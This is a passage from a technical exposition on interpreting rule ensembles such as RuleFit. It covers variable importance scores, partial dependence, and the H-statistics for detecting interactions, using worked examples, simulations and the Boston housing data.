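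These choices affect the importance scores because the scores use the coefficients that remain after the lasso penalty. A rare rule gets a smaller coefficient than it would have had after scaling, or drops out. The lasso also determines whether a straight-line effect appears as one linear term or as several rules that approximate it in steps. In *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025) simulated data in which two inputs had purely linear effects, with slopes of 10 and 5, and noise made up about 80% of the output variance. RuleFit removed both linear terms and used rules to approximate the straight lines.

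### Scores for rules and linear terms

The importance of a rule with coefficient $a_k$ and support $s_k$ is

$$I_k = |a_k|\sqrt{s_k(1-s_k)}$$

and the importance of a linear term is

$$I_j = |b_j|\cdot \text{sd}\big(l_j(x_j)\big)$$

The importance score of a rule or linear term is the standard deviation of its contribution to the predictions, in the units of the output. In the worked model, the scores are 6 × 0.433 = 2.60 for $r_1$, 2 × 0.4 = 0.80 for $r_2$, and 3 × 0.289 = 0.87 for the linear term $-3x_2$.

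These scores take very little computation because the formula uses only the coefficients, the supports and the spread of each linear term. Shuffling requires new predictions for every case and every input.

A rule and its opposite get the same score. Replacing "$x_3$ above 0.8" with "$x_3$ at most 0.8" changes the coefficient from 2 to −2 and the model's constant from 10 to 12, and leaves every prediction unchanged. For this reason, when a tree's first split produces both a rule and its opposite, Fokkema's R package `pre`, which reimplements RuleFit, drops one of them from the list of candidate rules. It also drops exact duplicates of earlier rules. The package can divide the scores by the standard deviation of the output, which lets analysts compare models of outputs in different units.

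### Scores for one case or a group of cases

Friedman and Popescu also defined a local score, which measures how much a term matters to the prediction for a single case $x$:

$$I_k(x) = \big|a_k\,(r_k(x) - s_k)\big| \qquad\qquad I_j(x) = \big|b_j\,(l_j(x_j) - \bar l_j)\big|$$

The bar marks an average over the training cases. The score is how much the prediction would change if one deleted the term and adjusted the constant to keep the average prediction the same.

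In the worked model, both rules fire for the case with $x_1$ = 0.8, $x_2$ = 0.6 and $x_3$ = 0.9. The local scores are 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 for $r_1$, 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for $r_2$, and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for the linear term. Neither rule fires for the case with $x_1$ = 0.3, $x_2$ = 0.9 and $x_3$ = 0.5. The rule $r_1$ still scores 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, because the prediction is 1.5 lower than it would be with the rule replaced by its average.

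A rare rule matters a lot where it fires and very little elsewhere. The global score is the root mean square of the local scores. For $r_1$, a quarter of the cases score 4.5 and the rest score 1.5, so the global score is again 2.60.

For a group of cases, such as those with the highest 10% of predictions, Friedman and Popescu take the plain average of the local scores instead. The plain average for $r_1$ over all the cases would be 2.25. For rare rules, the plain average is a much smaller fraction of the global score, only a fifth at a support of 1%. A rule's score for a group therefore isn't directly comparable with its global score.

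The local scores are absolute values, so they don't show whether a term raised or lowered the prediction. The `explain` function in `pre` keeps the signs, according to the package's current manual, *Prediction Rule Ensembles* (Fokkema and Christoffersen, 2026). A rule contributes its coefficient if it fires and zero if it doesn't. For the case above where both rules fire, the contributions are +6, +2 and −1.8. The signs depend on the point of comparison, however. In the manual's example, a model of ozone levels with only linear terms, the contributions of the month and the day change sign when the analyst measures each variable from its average instead of from zero.

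### From rules to inputs

The importance of an input adds up the scores of all the terms that contain it, after dividing each rule's score equally among the rule's inputs:

$$J_l(x) = I_l(x) + \sum_{k \text{ with } x_l} \frac{I_k(x)}{m_k}$$

where $m_k$ is the number of inputs in rule $k$. Without the division, a rule with three inputs would count three times in the totals. The same formula with global scores in place of local ones gives the global importance.

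In the worked model, the importance of $r_1$ is 2.60, split equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$. The global scores are therefore 1.30 for $x_1$, 0.87 + 1.30 = 2.17 for $x_2$, and 0.80 for $x_3$.

Fokkema's `pre` package divides a rule's score by the number of conditions in the rule, whereas RuleFit divides it by the number of inputs. For the rule "$x_6$ above 0.25, $x_6$ below 0.75 and $x_2$ above 0.5", RuleFit gives half the score to each input, while `pre` gives two thirds to $x_6$ and one third to $x_2$.

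The two methods differ more in how they score groups of cases. For a group, `pre` replaces each term's standard deviation over all the cases with its standard deviation within the group. In the worked model, the highest 10% of predictions are those above about 14.1, and the rule $r_1$ fires for every case in this group. Friedman and Popescu's average gives 2.25 for $x_1$, 2.72 for $x_2$ and 1.00 for $x_3$. Under the formula in `pre`, $x_1$ scores zero because $r_1$ doesn't vary within the group, even though every case in the group must have $x_1$ above 0.5. Friedman and Popescu's scores measure what distinguishes the group from the average case, whereas those in `pre` measure what varies inside it.

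### The simulated test

Friedman and Popescu tested the scores on the artificial problem from the first section. Each of its 100 inputs took one of the ten values 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, independently of the others. The target function used only eight of them:

$$F^*(x) = 9\prod_{j=1}^{3} e^{-3(1-x_j)^2} - 0.8\,e^{-2(x_4-x_5)} + 2\sin^2(\pi x_6) - 2.5(x_7 - x_8)$$

The noise had half the standard deviation of this function. Friedman and Popescu chose the constants so that the eight inputs would have roughly equal importance. These are the top six of the model's 351 terms, with scores scaled so that the highest is 100:

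| Term | Score | Support | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_6$ from 0.25 to 0.75 | 100 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| $x_1$ at least 0.35, $x_2$ and $x_3$ at least 0.45 | 99 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Linear term for $x_7$ | 83 | – | −0.81 |
| Linear term for $x_8$ | 63 | – | 0.61 |
| $x_6$ from 0.35 to 0.85 | 61 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| $x_4$ below 0.35, $x_5$ at least 0.45 | 58 | 0.25 | −0.38 |

The list contains all eight relevant inputs and none of the 92 noise inputs, and it groups $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, as the target function does. No noise input scored more than 5% of what the relevant inputs scored. The setting was favourable because the inputs were independent, so a noise input could not gain importance through correlation with a relevant one.

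The coefficients are much less reliable than the ranking. The true slopes for $x_7$ and $x_8$ are −2.5 and 2.5, but the fitted linear terms have slopes of −0.81 and 0.61, about a third and a quarter as large. The model's error against the target function could hardly be as low as 0.18 if these terms were its whole response to the two inputs, so other terms, presumably rules about $x_7$ and $x_8$, must supply the rest of the response.

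The rule about $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ understates their joint effect even more. It adds 0.79 when it fires, but the first part of the target function reaches 8.2 when all three inputs are at 0.9. Dozens of overlapping rules probably make up the difference. On their own, the top six terms identify the right inputs but give badly wrong sizes for their effects.

The scores for groups of predictions also matched the function. The inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ dominated the highest 10% of predictions, because their joint term is large only when all three are high. For the lowest 10%, $x_4$ to $x_8$ mattered most.

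The local scores for a case with every input at 0.5 look less convincing. Friedman and Popescu report that $x_6$, $x_7$ and $x_8$ were somewhat more influential than the rest. This makes sense for $x_6$, whose term in the target function is at its maximum of 2, against an average of 1. But the average of $x_7$ is 0.45, so moving it from its average to 0.5 changes the target function by only 0.125. The fitted linear term contributes 0.81 × 0.05 = 0.04, so most of the local score for $x_7$ must come from rules.

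A series of rules that approximates a falling line in steps would produce this result. For a case in the middle, about half of the rules raise the prediction relative to the average and the rest lower it. These contributions nearly cancel in the prediction, but the local score adds their absolute values. The score would be almost zero if the lasso had used a single linear term instead. The local importance of an input can thus depend on whether the lasso represents its effect with rules or a linear term.

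### A rule for five neighbourhoods

The most important of the 215 terms in Friedman and Popescu's Boston model was a linear term for the percentage of lower-status residents, with a slope of −0.40. Next came a linear term for the share of old houses, with a score of 37, and then seven rules. Three of these rules are enough to check the formula:

| Rule | Coefficient | Support | Standard deviation | Product | Published score |
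|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very close to employment centres, pupil–teacher ratio above 17.9, lower-status share below 10.5% | 10.1 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 1.00 | 36 |
| More than 6.62 rooms, nitric oxide below 0.67 | 2.26 | 0.23 | 0.421 | 0.95 | 35 |
| Fewer than 7.45 rooms, not very close to employment centres, tax rate above 219 | −2.27 | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.74 | 26 |

If a product of 1.00 corresponds to a score of 36, the top score of 100 corresponds to a product of 2.78, and the other two products match their published scores to within a point. Dividing 2.78 by the linear term's slope of 0.40 gives a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points for the lower-status share.

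The first rule in the table fires for only five of the 506 neighbourhoods, two in Back Bay and all three in Beacon Hill, but ranks third in the model. It adds $10,100 to the prediction for each of them. The second rule, about rooms and pollution, adds $2,260 for about 116 neighbourhoods and ranks just below the first. Their scores are similar because the score uses the standard deviation, which squares deviations before averaging them and so gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones. With the average absolute deviation, the second rule would score four times as much as the first.

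Both rankings are valid, but they serve different purposes. The rule matters little for explaining a typical prediction and much more for finding where the model departs most from the average. However, its coefficient depends on only five house prices, and the unscaled penalty is meant to discourage rules with so little support. The rule kept a nonzero coefficient despite the heavy penalty, so those five prices must have been far above what the other terms predicted.

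Input scores varied a lot between groups. For the 10% of neighbourhoods with the lowest predictions, the lower-status share was more than twice as important as any other input. For the highest 10%, the number of rooms was the most important input, and the pupil–teacher ratio was nearly as important as the lower-status share. In the single neighbourhood of Manchester, the number of rooms and the tax rate mattered more than they did on average, and the lower-status share mattered much less. Shuffling, as Breiman defined it, gives only one score per input for the whole dataset, and Friedman and Popescu saw no easy way to extend it to single predictions.

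### The spread of a partial dependence curve

Partial dependence offers another way to score an input, which avoids both the absolute values and the equal split. Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, proposed scoring an input by how much its partial dependence curve varies. A flat curve means that the average prediction hardly depends on the input. For a numerical input with $k$ distinct values $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the score is the standard deviation of the curve's heights:

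$$i(x_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\Big(F_j(v_m) - \bar F_j\Big)^2}$$

where $\bar F_j$ is the average height. For a categorical input, the score is the range of the heights divided by four, which is a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

The method works for any model that can make predictions. In a linear model whose inputs are independent and share the same range, the scores are proportional to the absolute coefficients. Greenwell and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases with slopes of 3 and −5. The ratio between the two scores was 1.65, and the exact ratio is 1.67. They also fitted a neural network to 500 cases of a standard problem in which five of the ten inputs were noise. Their score ranked the five relevant inputs highest. Two older methods, which compute importance from the network's connection weights, each ranked a noise input above a relevant one.

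Greenwell and colleagues caution that extreme input values can cause large swings in the curve and inflate the score. The formula also weights every distinct value equally, however many cases have it. If a numerical input is 1 for 1% of the cases and 0 for the rest, and the curve rises by 2 between them, the formula gives 1.41, while the standard deviation over the cases is only 0.20. Weighting the curve's heights by the number of cases is easy and makes the score comparable with RuleFit's.

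A more serious weakness is that a curve can be flat even when its input has a strong effect, as the previous section showed. Suppose a model adds 6 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both above 0.5 and subtracts 6 when $x_1$ is above 0.5 and $x_2$ is not. Raising $x_1$ above 0.5 increases half of the predictions by 6 and decreases the other half by 6, so the curve for $x_1$ is flat and its score is zero. RuleFit's formula gives $x_1$ a score of 2.60.

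*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) distinguishes an input's main effect, which is only its average influence, from its total effect, which includes all its interactions. The total effect should never be smaller than the main effect, and the two should be equal only when the input doesn't interact with any other. The spread of a partial dependence curve measures a main effect. When the inputs are independent, half the permutation score measures the total effect, because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance.

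### Why the scores disagree on the worked model

The next table gives every score in the units of the output, so the shuffling row shows the square root of half the permutation score. The last column shows the score $x_2$ would have if the linear term were $+3x_2$ instead of $-3x_2$. The scores of $x_1$ and $x_3$ would stay the same.

| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_2$ with slope +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
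| RuleFit importance | 1.30 | 2.17 | 0.80 | 2.17 |
| Spread of the partial dependence curve | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 2.29 |
| Shuffling | 2.12 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 2.74 |
| RuleFit importance, signs kept | 1.30 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.89 |

RuleFit's importance measure ranks $x_2$ first by a wide margin, but the partial dependence curves and the shuffling both rank $x_1$ first. All three agree on $x_3$, which appears in one rule and has no interactions.

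The disagreement comes from the absolute values in RuleFit's formula. A high $x_2$ lowers the prediction by up to 3 through the linear term and may raise it by 6 through the rule, but the formula adds the two sizes, 0.87 and 1.30, as if both terms moved the prediction in the same direction. In the last column, where the slope is +3, both terms do raise the prediction, and $x_2$ is the most important input on every measure. RuleFit's score is still 2.17, although raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 when $x_1$ is 0.8 now adds 9 to the prediction instead of 3.

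Keeping the signs until the end corrects the ranking. Each score in the bottom row is the standard deviation across cases of an input's summed signed contributions, with each rule still divided equally among its inputs. The score of $x_2$ drops to 1.15, just below that of $x_1$. The calculation needs one pass over the data, so it takes little more computation than the original.

### Two models that nearly agree

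Spadaccini and colleagues criticise both the absolute values and the equal split, using a pair of models with three independent inputs that follow the standard normal distribution:

$$F(x) = x_1 + I(x_1 < -1) + I(x_2 < 3,\ x_3 \ge 0)$$

$$G(x) = x_1 + I(x_3 \ge 0)$$

Here $I$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the model $F$, the rule "$x_1$ below −1" raises the prediction where the linear term makes it lowest, so it weakens the effect of $x_1$. The combined contribution of $x_1$ has a standard deviation of 0.81 in $F$ and 1 in $G$. But RuleFit gives $x_1$ a higher importance score in $F$ (1.37) than in $G$ (1), because it adds 0.37 for the rule.

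The equal split distorts the scores of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The condition "$x_2$ below 3" holds for 99.9% of cases, so $x_2$ has almost no influence on $F$, and the spread of its partial dependence curve is about 0.02. RuleFit still divides the rule's score of 0.5 equally between its two inputs, so $x_2$ gets 0.25. The score of $x_3$ falls from 0.5 in $G$ to 0.25 in $F$, although the two models depend on $x_3$ in nearly the same way. Spadaccini and colleagues point out that removing the absolute values would fix the problem with $x_1$ but not the unfair split.

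An input can get a high score even when it has no influence on the predictions. The two rules from the first section both contain $x_1$ and $x_2$, but together they add 6 whenever $x_1$ is above 0.5, regardless of $x_2$. Each rule scores 2.60, and RuleFit splits that score equally between the two inputs, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ both get 2.60 in total. A single rule, "$x_1$ above 0.5" with a coefficient of 6, makes the same predictions but results in a score of 3 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Zhu and Apley list properties that any importance score should have, including zero importance for an input that never changes the predictions, which RuleFit's formula does not guarantee.

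The lasso makes this example unlikely in practice. Both versions have the same training error, but the two rules add 12 to the sum of absolute coefficients and the single rule adds 6, so the lasso will always choose the single rule if it is a candidate. It often is, because RuleFit turns every tree node into a rule. For example, a tree that splits on $x_1$ and then on $x_2$ yields "$x_1$ above 0.5" from the upper node.

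The simpler rule may still be missing, because a tree that splits on $x_2$ first yields no rule about $x_1$ alone, and the model then needs another tree to provide one. Spadaccini and colleagues avoid this problem in their method, RuleSHAP, by combining the conditions on each path in every possible way. A path with three conditions then gives seven rules instead of RuleFit's three.

For the model $F$, the lasso penalty doesn't favour the simpler rule even when it is available. The rule "$x_2$ below 3 and $x_3$ at least 0" and the simpler "$x_3$ at least 0" both need a coefficient of 1, so they add the same amount to the penalty. Only the training error can separate them, and they differ for fewer than one case in a thousand. With a few hundred training cases, the two rules will often be identical in the data, and the lasso then keeps one by chance. The score of $x_2$ is either 0.25 or zero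 depending on which rule it keeps, although the predictions are the same. RuleSHAP avoids this by penalising longer rules more heavily and by replacing the equal split with Shapley values, which credit an input according to how much its own condition changes the prediction.

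## Finding interactions from partial dependence, 2008 onwards

An importance score measures how much an input matters, but not whether its effect depends on other inputs. To represent an interaction between two inputs, a rule ensemble needs a rule containing both. Finding such a rule doesn't prove there is an interaction, though, because these rules can cancel each other out, as in the first section. Friedman and Popescu therefore used partial dependence to look for interactions in the model as a whole.

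### The H-statistics

If two inputs $x_j$ and $x_k$ don't interact, the model is the sum of one function that doesn't involve $x_j$ and another that doesn't involve $x_k$. Now fix both inputs and average over all the others. The first function then varies only with $x_k$ and the second only with $x_j$, so the joint partial dependence surface is the sum of the two separate curves:

$$F_{jk}(x_j, x_k) = F_j(x_j) + F_k(x_k)$$

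All the functions here are centred. The derivation doesn't assume independent inputs, so any gap between the two sides means that the fitted model contains an interaction. The H-statistic for a pair expresses the size of the gap as a fraction of the surface's variation over the $N$ training cases:

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jk}^2(x_{ij}, x_{ik})}$$

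In the worked model, the surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is $6r_1 - 3x_2$, centred. Subtracting the two curves leaves +1.5 when both inputs are on the same side of 0.5 and −1.5 when they are on opposite sides, so the interaction has a variance of 2.25. The surface has a variance of 5.25, which is 6.75 from the rule plus 0.75 from the linear term, minus 2.25 because the two terms are negatively correlated. The squared H is therefore 2.25 / 5.25 = 0.43, and H is 0.65. H is zero for both pairs that include $x_3$.

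Checking every pair is tedious when there are many inputs, so Friedman and Popescu start with a statistic that tests one input against all the others together:

$$H_j^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F(x_i) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_{\setminus j}(x_{i\setminus j})\big]^2}{\sum_i F^2(x_i)}$$

Here $F_{\setminus j}$ is the partial dependence on all inputs except $x_j$. For a given case, it is the average prediction when $x_j$ takes each of its values in the data in turn. The denominator is now the variance of the predictions, which is 5.89 in the worked model, since $2r_2$ adds 0.64 to the 5.25. The squared H is 2.25 / 5.89 = 0.38 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$, because they share the model's only interaction, and zero for $x_3$. The analyst then computes the pairwise statistics only for the inputs found to interact, and can skip inputs with negligible importance from the start.

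An input that interacts with two others may do so separately, or all three may interact jointly, meaning that the interaction between two of them depends on the value of the third. The statistic for three inputs compares their joint function with everything that the pairs and single inputs can explain:

$$H_{jkl}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \big[F_{jkl} - F_{jk} - F_{jl} - F_{kl} + F_j + F_k + F_l\big]^2}{\sum_i F_{jkl}^2}$$

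Each pair's surface contains the curves of both its inputs. Subtracting the three surfaces therefore removes every curve twice, and the last three terms add each curve back once. If a model consists of one rule with three independent conditions, each true for half the cases, the squared H is 1/7 for the three inputs together and 1/3 for each pair.

Computing H is slow for most models. Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, put the number of predictions for each pair on the order of $N^2$, which is 25 million for 5,000 cases. Sampling the cases saves time but makes the estimate noisier. A rule ensemble needs less computation, because a rule that contains only one of the two inputs adds the same step to the pair's surface as to that input's curve, so it drops out of the numerator. Only rules that contain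 both inputs remain, and a pair that never shares a rule has an H of exactly zero.

### What one rule contributes

A model with a single rule shows what H responds to. Suppose the rule has the coefficient $a$ and two independent conditions, which hold for shares $p$ and $q$ of the cases. Write $A$ and $B$ for the conditions, each worth 1 or 0. The centred surface is $a(AB - pq)$, and the centred curves are $aq(A - p)$ and $ap(B - q)$. Subtracting the curves from the surface leaves $a(A-p)(B-q)$. The variance of this product is $a^2p(1-p)q(1-q)$, and the variance of the surface is $a^2pq(1-pq)$, so

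$$H^2 = \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

The rule's coefficient cancels out of H. If one condition almost always holds, one factor in the numerator is close to zero, and so is H. Spadaccini and colleagues used an extreme case, the rule "$x_2$ below 3 and $x_3$ at least 0", to argue against RuleFit's equal split. The rule's first condition holds for 99.9% of cases, and the formula gives a squared H of about 0.001.

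Rare conditions have the opposite effect. Each rule in the table has a coefficient of 6 and two equally common conditions. The last column gives the standard deviation of the interaction, in the units of the output.

| Each condition holds for | Rule fires for | Squared H | Interaction's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of cases | 81% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 50% of cases | 25% | 0.33 | 1.50 |
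| 10% of cases | 1% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The rules in the top and bottom rows have interactions of the same size, but squared H is sixteen times as large for the rarer rule. A rare rule barely changes the separate partial dependence curves, so almost all of its effect on the joint surface counts as interaction, and H is high. This also explains most of the later criticism of the statistic.

### Interactions that exist only in the fitted model

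A fitted model can contain interactions that the target function lacks, which Friedman and Popescu call spurious interactions. They are most likely when inputs are highly correlated. Suppose two inputs have identical values in every training case. The rules "$x_1$ above 0.8" and "$x_1$ above 0.8 and $x_2$ above 0.8" then fire for the same cases, so swapping one for the other does not change the lasso's fit or penalty. If both conditions hold for a fifth of the cases, a model consisting of the first rule has an H of zero and one consisting of the second has a squared H of 0.36, but the data cannot determine which model is right.

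Friedman and Popescu proposed discouraging such rules when the trees are grown. When the algorithm compares possible splits of a node, it multiplies an input's estimated improvement by a factor $\kappa$ greater than 1 if the path to the node already contains a split on that input. With $\kappa$ = 1.2, an improvement of 0.9 from splitting on $x_1$ again counts as 1.08 and beats an improvement of 1.0 from a new input. Once a path has used one of two highly correlated inputs, the other is therefore less likely to enter the same rule, though it can still enter the model through other rules. A $\kappa$ that is too large would also keep out real interactions, so Friedman and Popescu recommend the largest value that doesn't reduce accuracy on cases not used in the fit.

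The incentive works less well against other kinds of association among the inputs, and it can't prevent chance patterns in a finite sample. H is therefore usually above zero even if the target function has no interactions. To find out how high it gets by chance, Friedman and Popescu create artificial data in which they know that there is nothing to find:

1. Fit a model without interactions to the real data. In RuleFit, this means growing only trees with two leaves, so that every rule contains one input.
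2. Compute each case's error under this model, and shuffle the errors among the cases.
3. Add the shuffled errors to the model's predictions to get artificial outputs. Leave the inputs as they are.
4. Fit a full rule ensemble to the artificial data, with the same settings as for the real data, and compute its H-statistics.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and compare the real H with the resulting values.

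For a yes/no output, the procedure draws each artificial output at random, with the probability that the interaction-free model predicts, instead of using the errors. This method, a form of parametric bootstrap, preserves the inputs and their correlations, the main effects, and the amount of noise. An H that stands out from those computed on the artificial data is therefore hard to attribute to any of these, although the comparison depends on how well the interaction-free model fits.

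The main drawback is that every artificial dataset requires a complete new fit. The `pre` package draws 10 by default, and Fokkema and Christoffersen advise users to draw at least 100. Ten is too few for a convincing test because, even if there is no interaction, the real H has a one in eleven chance of exceeding all ten artificial values. With 100 datasets, the chance is about 1%. For each input, the package plots the real H next to the median and the 5% and 95% quantiles of the artificial values. Fokkema and Christoffersen note that nobody has yet studied the error rates of these tests in detail.

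### What the method found in 2008

Friedman and Popescu tested the method on the artificial problem with 100 inputs, of which only eight matter. They subtracted the average of ten bootstrap runs from each H. The inputs $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ had strong interactions, $x_4$ and $x_5$ had somewhat weaker ones, and the other five inputs they plotted had none. In the pairwise statistics, $x_1$ interacted only with $x_2$ and $x_3$, and $x_4$ and $x_5$ interacted only with each other. The three-way statistics showed that $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact jointly with $x_3$ and with nothing else. These results match the structure of the target function, which contains a product of one function each of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and a separate term in $x_4 - x_5$.

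They chose this target to illustrate the statistics, and they point out that real problems seldom separate so sharply into strong interactions and none. Even here, the squared H computed from the target function is modest, at about 0.20 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and 0.13 for $x_4$ and $x_5$. It is only 0.05 for the three-way interaction, because the curves and pairwise surfaces explain 95% of the variation in the product of the three functions.

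In the Boston housing data, the method flagged five of the 13 inputs: nitric oxide, the number of rooms, the distance to employment centres, the pupil–teacher ratio and the percentage of lower-status residents (LSTAT). Friedman and Popescu examined two of these further and found that the number of rooms interacted with nitric oxide and with the pupil–teacher ratio, and that LSTAT interacted with nitric oxide and with the distance to employment centres. They plotted the surfaces for these four pairs, and one shows predicted prices rising sharply where LSTAT and the distance are both very small.

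They found no evidence of three-way interactions involving either rooms or LSTAT. The highly ranked rule for five neighbourhoods in Back Bay and Beacon Hill combines LSTAT with two other inputs, but it applies so rarely that its three-way part is probably too small a share of the joint function to stand out from the bootstrap values.

The improvement in accuracy from allowing interactions is some indirect evidence that the Boston interactions are real. It reduced the Boston model's error, relative to always guessing the median, from 0.37 to 0.33, so most of that model's accuracy doesn't depend on interactions. In the artificial problem, the relative error fell from 0.61 to 0.49.

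### The problem with the denominator

The worked model's linear term, $-3x_2$, is not part of any interaction, but it affects H. The squared H for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.43 with this term, but would be 0.33 without it and 0.23 if its slope were +3. The interaction has a standard deviation of 1.5 in all three cases, and only the variance of the surface changes.

Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, prove that this holds generally: the main effects of the two inputs cancel in the numerator of H but remain in the denominator. They then showed that it can reverse a ranking. They simulated 1,000 cases with four inputs uniform on −1 to 1, and fitted a linear model with the correct terms:

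$$x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_1x_3 + x_1x_2x_3$$

$x_2$ interacts equally with $x_1$ and $x_3$, and H was on average the same for the two pairs. Reducing the slope of $x_1$ from 1 to 0.1 raised H for $x_1$ and $x_2$, although their interaction hadn't changed. By exact calculation, the squared H increases from 0.14 to 0.25. In another version with small main effects, H was close to 1 for both pairs, even though one interaction was twice as strong as the other.

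Strong main effects can also hide an interaction. In a harder simulation with ten inputs, $x_1$ had a slope of 6. In one of the two fitted models, H failed to detect the interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ in most of the 30 repetitions. Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the large main effect may be the reason. Their own method, which groups cases whose predictions respond to an input in similar ways, found the true interactions in both models and no others. They designed these tests to expose the weaknesses of rival methods, but the effect of the denominator follows from the formula for H.

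The trouble is worst when the surface is nearly flat. Inglis and colleagues warn that small fluctuations in the numerator can then produce a very high H. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026) shows that as a surface shrinks towards zero, its squared H stays at 1 if the surface is purely an interaction and at 0 if it is additive. A spurious interaction may therefore keep a high score even as it fades away in a model that improves with more data.

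A simple remedy is to leave out the denominator. Inglis and colleagues use the square root of the average squared gap,

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big[F_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - F_j(x_{ij}) - F_k(x_{ik})\big]^2}$$

which has the units of the output. It is the quantity in the last column of the table above, and equals 1.5 for $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the worked model, whatever the slope of the linear term.

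*Beyond Interaction Scores* proves that the squared size of the estimated interaction, which the paper calls energy, ranks pairs correctly if the estimated surfaces are accurate enough. Let $d$ be the size of the weakest true interaction, and suppose every estimated surface is within $e$ of the true one. The estimated interaction is then at least $d - e$ for every pair that interacts and at most $e$ for every other pair. If $e$ is less than half of $d$, every pair that interacts ranks above every pair that doesn't. H can't have this guarantee, because a tiny error in a flat surface can give any score between 0 and 1.

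Friedman and Popescu partly foresaw the problem. They noted that an interaction can be statistically significant but have little influence on the predictions. For analysts who want only the influential interactions, they suggested replacing the pair's denominator with the variance of all the predictions, which gives 0.38 in the worked model. Every pair then has the same denominator, so this version ranks pairs in the same order as the unnormalised one. Either is better than the original H for choosing which interactions to examine. The original is still useful once the analyst has chosen a pair, because it measures how much of the surface two separate curves would miss.

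Changing the denominator doesn't recover interactions that averaging removes. In the REPID simulation, the term $x_1x_2x_3$ contributes nothing to the partial dependence surface for $x_1$ and $x_2$ because $x_3$ has mean zero, so no pairwise statistic detects it, normalised or not. The three-way statistic and the statistic for one input against all others both include it.

### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs can raise or lower H. The example with two identical inputs showed how a spurious interaction can raise it. In the REPID simulation, raising the correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ to about 0.9 lowered H for that pair. Because the interaction term $x_1x_2$ was positive, the positive correlation made the surface vary more, which increased the denominator. H was then lower for this pair than for $x_2$ and $x_3$, although the two interactions were equally strong.

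The unnormalised version removes only the part of this problem caused by the denominator, and Inglis and colleagues admit that correlated inputs may still produce some of its large values. Their example probably has this problem. They fitted a random forest to data on 777 US colleges to predict the number of new students, and the heatmap of interactions highlighted three inputs: applications received, applicants accepted and full-time undergraduates. All three depend on the size of the college, so they are presumably highly correlated, which makes it hard to tell how much of the interaction is real. Partial dependence also relies on predictions for combinations that hardly occur, such as a college with few applications and many undergraduates.

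Correlated inputs remain a problem for newer methods. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses a score similar to $H_j$, based on how much an input's effect varies among cases. An interaction with one input also raises the scores of other inputs closely correlated with it, so the method may identify the wrong partner. According to the paper, REPID has the same limitation. *Near-axis quasi-isodynamic database* (2026), a study of designs for fusion devices, still reports pairwise H values, but warns that they can mislead when inputs are very strongly correlated.

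### How large is a large H?

H runs from 0 to 1, but nobody has established which values count as high. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues make this point in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) and illustrate it with a simulation in which the output depended on $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and only $x_1$ and $x_2$ interacted. The input $x_3$ was a noisy copy of $x_2$, and $x_4$ had no effect. They fitted a support vector machine, a flexible model that doesn't use trees, to 300 or 500 cases. H was above zero even for $x_4$, and for $x_3$ it was high enough that some thresholds would have wrongly counted $x_3$ as interacting.

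Analysts choose thresholds for H anyway. *A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H for all six pairs of inputs to a small neural network that predicts how much sunlight snow reflects. The values range from 0.04 to 0.18. The study treats any H below 0.2 as weak because its square is below 5%. This threshold is sensible for judging whether separate curves describe the network well, although the 5% refers to the variation of each pair's surface, not to the variance of the predictions as the study states. It would be risky for deciding whether an interaction exists, since the three-way interaction in Friedman and Popescu's target function has an H of only 0.23, just above it.

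Comparing scores with a reference distribution avoids the need for an arbitrary threshold. The 2008 bootstrap does this, as does PINT, which Herbinger, Wright and colleagues propose in the same paper. PINT scores each input by how much its effect differs from case to case, instead of using H. It then repeatedly shuffles the outputs among the cases, refits the model and recomputes the scores (100 times in their simulations). It flags an input if its real score exceeds the 95% quantile of the scores from the shuffled data. In the simulation with the noisy copy, PINT never flagged $x_3$ or $x_4$, and it almost always flagged $x_1$ and $x_2$.

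PINT creates its reference data by shuffling the outputs, which removes every effect, while the 2008 bootstrap removes only the interactions, which is closer to the analyst's question. But shuffling is simpler, because it needs no separate model without interactions, and its error rates are better studied. In 1,000 simulated datasets in which no input affected the output, PINT flagged each input about 5% of the time, as intended. When two inputs interacted strongly, it almost always detected them and hardly ever flagged the others. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues still call it a procedure, not a formal test. If inputs are strongly dependent and the model learns a spurious effect more easily than the true one, PINT's false alarm rate can exceed 5%.

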